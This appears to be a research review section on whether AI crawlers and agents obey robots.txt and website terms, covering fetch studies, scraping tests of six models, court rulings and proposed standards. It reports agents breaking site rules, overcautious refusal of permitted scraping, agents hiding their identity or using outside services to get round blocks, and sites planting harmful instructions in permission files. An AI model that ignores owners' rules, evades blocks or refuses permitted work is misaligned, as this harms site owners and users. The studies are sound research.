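Marro and colleagues attribute the success of robots.txt to roughly aligned incentives. The large search companies have followed it consistently because they got pages to index and site owners got visitors. AI companies offer owners much less in return. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, cite figures that the network company Cloudflare published in mid-2025. Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a site, while OpenAI's fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000.

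*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Taein Kim and colleagues, which found that scrapers comply less as the directives in robots.txt get stricter and that AI search crawlers rarely check the file. Agents that weigh a norm against their own goals would comply less with stricter rules, because waiting ten seconds between requests only slows a crawler, while a complete ban keeps it from the whole site. Some crawlers may also comply with a mild rule by accident, because they would not have fetched the few pages it covers anyway. Compliance with a site's mild rules is therefore little evidence that crawlers would obey a ban.

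### Does robots.txt cover a page that a user asked for?

Chen and colleagues studied AI search agents, which fetch pages when a user asks a question. From September to November 2026, they asked services from several companies about pages on two websites of their own and logged every request that reached the sites' servers. A unique code on each page let them match answers to requests.

| Company | How its fetcher identifies itself | Typical requests per question | Requested robots.txt |
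|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | 1 | no |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | 1 | yes |
| xAI | as an ordinary browser | 6 | none that could be traced to it |

Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour the file. However, their test sites allowed all crawlers, so no fetcher broke a prohibition. OpenAI's fetcher never requested robots.txt, so it could not adjust to the rules unless OpenAI learned of them some other way. The evidence on xAI is weaker because its fetcher was disguised as a browser, so any request it made for the file could not have been attributed to it.

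No service followed a server's instruction to wait, either. The researchers' servers answered some requests with an error and a header specifying a ten-second wait before retrying. OpenAI's fetcher retried too early after one kind of error and not at all after another, Anthropic's gave up, and xAI's sent its usual overlapping requests.

AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to fetches that a user requests. In documentation quoted by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI says that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User's fetches because a person initiates them. Anthropic says that its bots respect the file, and makes no exception for user-requested fetches. xAI's documentation does not address the question. The official robots.txt standard, published in 2022, defines rules for crawlers and does not cover fetches that a user triggers.

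OpenAI's argument that a person initiates these fetches has some force. People do not consult robots.txt before opening a page in a browser, and an agent that opens the same page for one of them puts no more load on the server. But Chen and colleagues cite research in which a single question triggered 10 to 40 fetches. In their own tests, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all used a page fetched for one customer to answer another customer's question. Reusing pages this way resembles a search index, which robots.txt was designed for. OpenAI's argument would be much stronger for a service that fetched a page for one person and then discarded it.

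An owner could avoid the question of interpretation by naming ChatGPT-User in the file, but whether the rule had any effect would then depend on OpenAI. In practice, the company that runs a fetcher decides which norms the fetcher follows, and can change that decision for all users at once. In mid-October 2026, for example, Anthropic's service began fetching a fresh copy of the researchers' pages marked "no-store", a marking it had previously ignored.

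Stored copies also make it harder to inform agents of new rules. After the researchers changed a page, OpenAI's service could give outdated answers for about half an hour, and sometimes longer, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave them for a day or more. If the market operator lowers its limit at noon, an agent that reads the rules page through one of these services may still find the old limit the next morning. None of the three services could read text that a page adds with JavaScript. OpenAI's also rejected Markdown and XML files, and xAI's read only the first half megabyte of a page. An operator can make a rule easier for agents to find by putting it on a short page in plain HTML.

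### Asking agents to scrape

Imperial and colleagues tested how six models respond when a user's request would break a site's rules but doesn't mention them. The basic request was to scrape the landing page of one of the 1,895 sites. Each agent had one tool, for fetching web addresses, and could use it up to five times. Fetching an ordinary page from one of the 1,626 sites that prohibited it counted as a violation, but fetching the site's robots.txt or terms did not.

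Given only the basic request, five models almost never complied with a site's rules, and Grok 4.2 complied on 11% of the sites. Mentioning that most websites have policies on scraping did not help, and no model exceeded 6%. When told to comply with the site's robots.txt and terms, Claude Opus 4.6 rose to 40.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 26.8%. The researchers also tried linking to the two documents, pasting their text into the prompt, and warning the agent that it was legally required to comply and that failing to do so might breach a contract or violate computer-crime law. A last version told the agent to ignore the rules.

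| Compliance on prohibiting sites | Links to the rules | Text of the rules and a legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.2 | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |

Much of the improvement came from the text of the rules, not the warning. When the prompt contained only the request and the pasted rules, GPT-5.2 complied on 73.9% of the sites, more than it did with the warning. Claude complied on 83.6% and Gemini on 75.2%. Qwen stayed at 2.9%, so even pasting in the rules made little difference for that model.

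Claude refused to scrape 98.5% of the sites that do not prohibit scraping, so its 99.7% in the last column is little evidence that it respects sites' rules. The words "ignore the terms" apparently triggered a refusal whatever the terms were. Comparing how often an agent declines on sites that prohibit scraping and on sites that don't can show whether it responds to a site's rules.

| | Declined, prohibiting sites | Declined, other sites | Difference in percentage points |
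|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, text of the rules | 83.6% | 8.2% | 75.4 |
| Gemini, text of the rules | 75.2% | 1.5% | 73.7 |
| Claude, told to ignore the rules | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.2 |
| People, basic request | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10.0 |
| People, legal warning | 65.1% | 45.8% | 19.3 |

The people in the table were 180 paid participants, who decided whether to press a "scrape" button for each of 15 sites. Imperial and colleagues describe the participants' compliance as comparable to the agents', but with the basic request people declined far more often than any model. Most of this was general caution, since they were nearly as reluctant to scrape sites that allow it. They also had no financial reason to scrape, because their pay was the same whatever they chose. Models that had the rules in the prompt were much better than people at telling apart sites that allow scraping and sites that don't.

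The researchers stress that violating a site's rules in this test was not necessarily illegal. Their labels are also rather coarse, since a robots.txt file that barred only one named AI crawler could count as prohibiting scraping by all six agents. This could have affected at most the 101 sites where the prohibition appeared only in robots.txt.

### Why reading the rules was not enough

The links had little effect even though the agents opened them. In trials with links, GPT-5.2 fetched robots.txt every time and the terms 82.8% of the time, but complied only 14.2% of the time.

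To find out why, Imperial and colleagues had another model classify the reasons that agents gave in a sample of 1,260 violations. The agents gave a reason in 535 of these. In 69.7% of those cases, they concluded from robots.txt that scraping was allowed and disregarded the terms. In another 18.5%, they misread the terms as allowing it. In fewer than 1%, they argued that terms of service are not legally binding.

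The agents' most common reason was that they found no prohibition in robots.txt. They mistook this (a weak permission) for the owner's express consent (a strong permission), although the website's terms prohibited scraping.

If the agents' stated reasons are the real ones, most of the violations they explained were failures of norm recognition, and better instructions on how the two documents fit together might prevent many of them. But agents gave no reason for most violations, and a reason given afterward may not be what produced the decision.

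The design of the test may also explain part of the gap between links and pasted text. To avoid copying whole pages, the researchers limited each fetch to 8,000 characters, whereas pasted terms could run to 100,000. If the limit also applied to legal pages, an agent that opened a long contract might never have seen a ban on scraping in its later sections. About 30% of the sites also blocked the researchers' own script from reading the terms, which the researchers then had to open by hand, and these sites probably blocked the agents too. The fact that an agent fetched a document is therefore weak evidence that it read the relevant rule.

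Pasting the text removes these obstacles, much as describing the relevant facts helped agents in simulated homes. But it also makes agents less likely to check the source. Claude requested the site's robots.txt in every trial when the prompt contained only the links, but in just 1.6% of trials when it also contained the text and the legal warning. GPT-5.2 fetched the file in 71% of those trials. A user who pasted in false or outdated terms would usually have misled Claude.

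Few users will paste a contract into a request. Imperial and colleagues suggest that model providers might have to supply such instructions themselves. A provider's software could fetch both documents in full and add the relevant clauses to the model's prompt before the first request for content. Website owners cannot do this, because they do not control the prompt.

### What courts have made of these notices

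Companies that ignore robots.txt face two main legal arguments, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Is Your Site's Robots.txt Giving Content to AI Models for Free*. One is that they circumvented a technical protection, which American copyright law forbids. The other is that they broke a contract.

The publisher Ziff Davis tried the circumvention argument against OpenAI in New York and lost in December 2025. According to *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding*, the court called robots.txt directives "merely requests" and compared them to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the court also dismissed a claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself. Judge Sidney Stein then refused to let the publisher amend its complaint with more allegations about how the industry treats such files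 (*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

The court decided that robots.txt is not a barrier, or in the terms used here, that it does not regiment anything. It did not decide whether ignoring the file could violate some other duty. The comparison with the sign is apt, and it leaves that question open, because a sign does not keep anyone off a lawn, but a visitor who walks past it may still be breaking the park's rules.

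Terms of service have a firmer basis because people can accept them as a contract, which gives the website's owner institutional power over those who do. Pattison and colleagues describe a case between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, in which the courts allowed scraping of public data but upheld LinkedIn's right to enforce the scraping ban in its terms. In a 2024 case between Meta and the company Bright Data, a court allowed scraping by a program that was not logged in. So the terms clearly bind the purchasing firm, which signed up to the market, but perhaps not an agent's owner who has never opened an account. The agents in the scraping test fetched public landing pages, where the legal position is least clear.

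A website owner may also have a claim if automated visits harm its servers. Pattison and colleagues mention a court order from 2000 against a company whose crawler produced about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. But in 2003, California's highest court rejected a claim by Intel over mass emails because the emails had not damaged or impaired its computers. Owners who rely on this argument need evidence of harm, not just of a broken rule.

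The first major appeal about a shopping agent concerned Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Its assistant can shop on Amazon in a user's account. Amazon told Perplexity that it did not permit this, and in March 2026 it obtained a court order against Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. An appeals court cancelled the order in August. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon directly. The federal law punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, and that word does not cover software. The court rejected the Californian claim too, because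 the user, not Perplexity, had gained access.

The ruling concerns only a preliminary order under these two laws, and the case continues. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes a passage in which the court declines to decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms it sets for its users. Amazon's rule is therefore still addressed to the customer, but not to the company that built the agent. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that ordinary people could face legal claims if they send an agent to a site without first researching whether its owner allows agents.

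### Proposed repairs

Much of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity was over Perplexity's decision not to have its assistant identify itself. If the assistant had done so, Amazon could have blocked it. Several proposals seek a better arrangement than undisclosed visits by agents and blanket blocking by websites.

| Measure | What it does | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Permission manifest | issues a site's rules and informs agents of them in a form software can check | make an agent read or follow them |
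| agents.txt | issues separate rules for different kinds of agent, informs agents of them, and lets servers enforce them by what agents declare | detect a false declaration |
| Agent identification | helps a site enforce its rules or block particular agents | make agents identify themselves, or prove their purpose |
| Shared normative infrastructure | would issue rules for sites and agents alike | take effect until legislators or companies adopt it |
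| Default blocking | blocks requests that look automated | reliably tell a customer's agent from a scraper |

Marro and colleagues propose a permission manifest, a file called agent-permissions.json. Each rule in it specifies a type of interaction, the part of the page it applies to and whether it is allowed, and can add a rate limit or require a person's approval. For example, the market operator could allow agents to submit its price-search form at most 100 times in 60 seconds. The software that drives the agent's browser would check the file before each action and block any that was not allowed, so no language model would have to interpret the limit. The site would issue the norm, and the developer would implement it as regimentation of their own agent.

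The file can also contain guidelines in plain English, for example that an agent must add "_bot" to its username. These go into the model's prompt, so a hostile site could use them to plant harmful instructions. Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the guidelines as untrusted text. They deliberately leave enforcement to each site. They expect the file to appeal more to shops and booking services than to sites funded by advertising, which lose money when a program rather than a person reads the page.

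The agents.txt file proposed by Bandara and colleagues has separate sections for personal agents, subscribers' agents, training crawlers and malicious bots. A personal agent might get a free daily allowance, while a training crawler would need a licence. The server would choose the section by reading a header in which the agent states its own purpose, so it could enforce an allowance but would rely on agents' honesty about which one they should get. A training crawler that declared "personal use" would get the personal allowance, and a malicious bot has no reason to declare itself malicious. Bandara and colleagues nevertheless write that, unlike robots.txt, the file is "not an honor system", because the server would apply the right section automatically.

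**Agent identification.** Bandara and colleagues want agents to sign their requests cryptographically, so that a server can check the signature against a public registry. An internet standards body is already working on signed requests for automated clients. Signatures would prevent one company's agent from posing as another's and let a website owner trace violations to the company responsible, but the owner could not tell from a signature what the company does with the page afterwards.

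Agents also have a reason not to identify themselves. De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, sent two declared automated visitors to 555 merchants' websites. On 105 of them, or 18.9%, neither could read the home page. The share was 29% for retailers and 43% for the 35 travel sites. The researchers examined four large merchants more closely, and three of them refused the declared visitors but let in an undeclared AI assistant working in a person's ordinary browser. The sample consisted of clients of two payment companies, so the percentages may not hold for the web as a whole. Still, if a site blocks every agent that identifies itself, an agent that wants to shop there does better by concealing what it is. Identification will spread only if declared agents get something in return, such as access at a limited rate.

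**Default blocking.** Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. According to de Valois-Franklin and colleagues, since July 2026 a large network has also by default blocked bots it classifies as agents from pages with advertisements on new domains. Blocking works without the agent's cooperation, but agents can get around it. In the scraping test, GPT-5.2 used outside services to fetch pages from 409 sites, a few of which had first blocked it. An agent that operates a user's own browser is even harder to recognise.

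**Shared normative infrastructure.** Pattison and colleagues propose rules that bind websites as well as agents. Under their proposal, anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authorised agent. Agents should identify their purpose and whom they act for, and sites should disclose how they treat agents. Sites should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and by the least restrictive means available. The market operator's limit of 100 queries would probably pass this test, because it protects the servers and still lets agents trade. Banning all agents because they ignore advertisements would be much harder to justify.

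Bandara and colleagues start from a similar principle, that an agent should have the same access as the person it represents, "no more, no less". A site owner can object that it opened its pages to people expecting them to read slowly and see the advertisements, and never agreed to give programs the same access. Both groups accept part of this objection. Pattison and colleagues accept restrictions that prevent real harm, and Bandara and colleagues exclude model training and services that collect content for many users at once from their principle. That exclusion may be wider than they intend, because it would cover the many search agents that now reuse a page fetched for one person to answer another's question.
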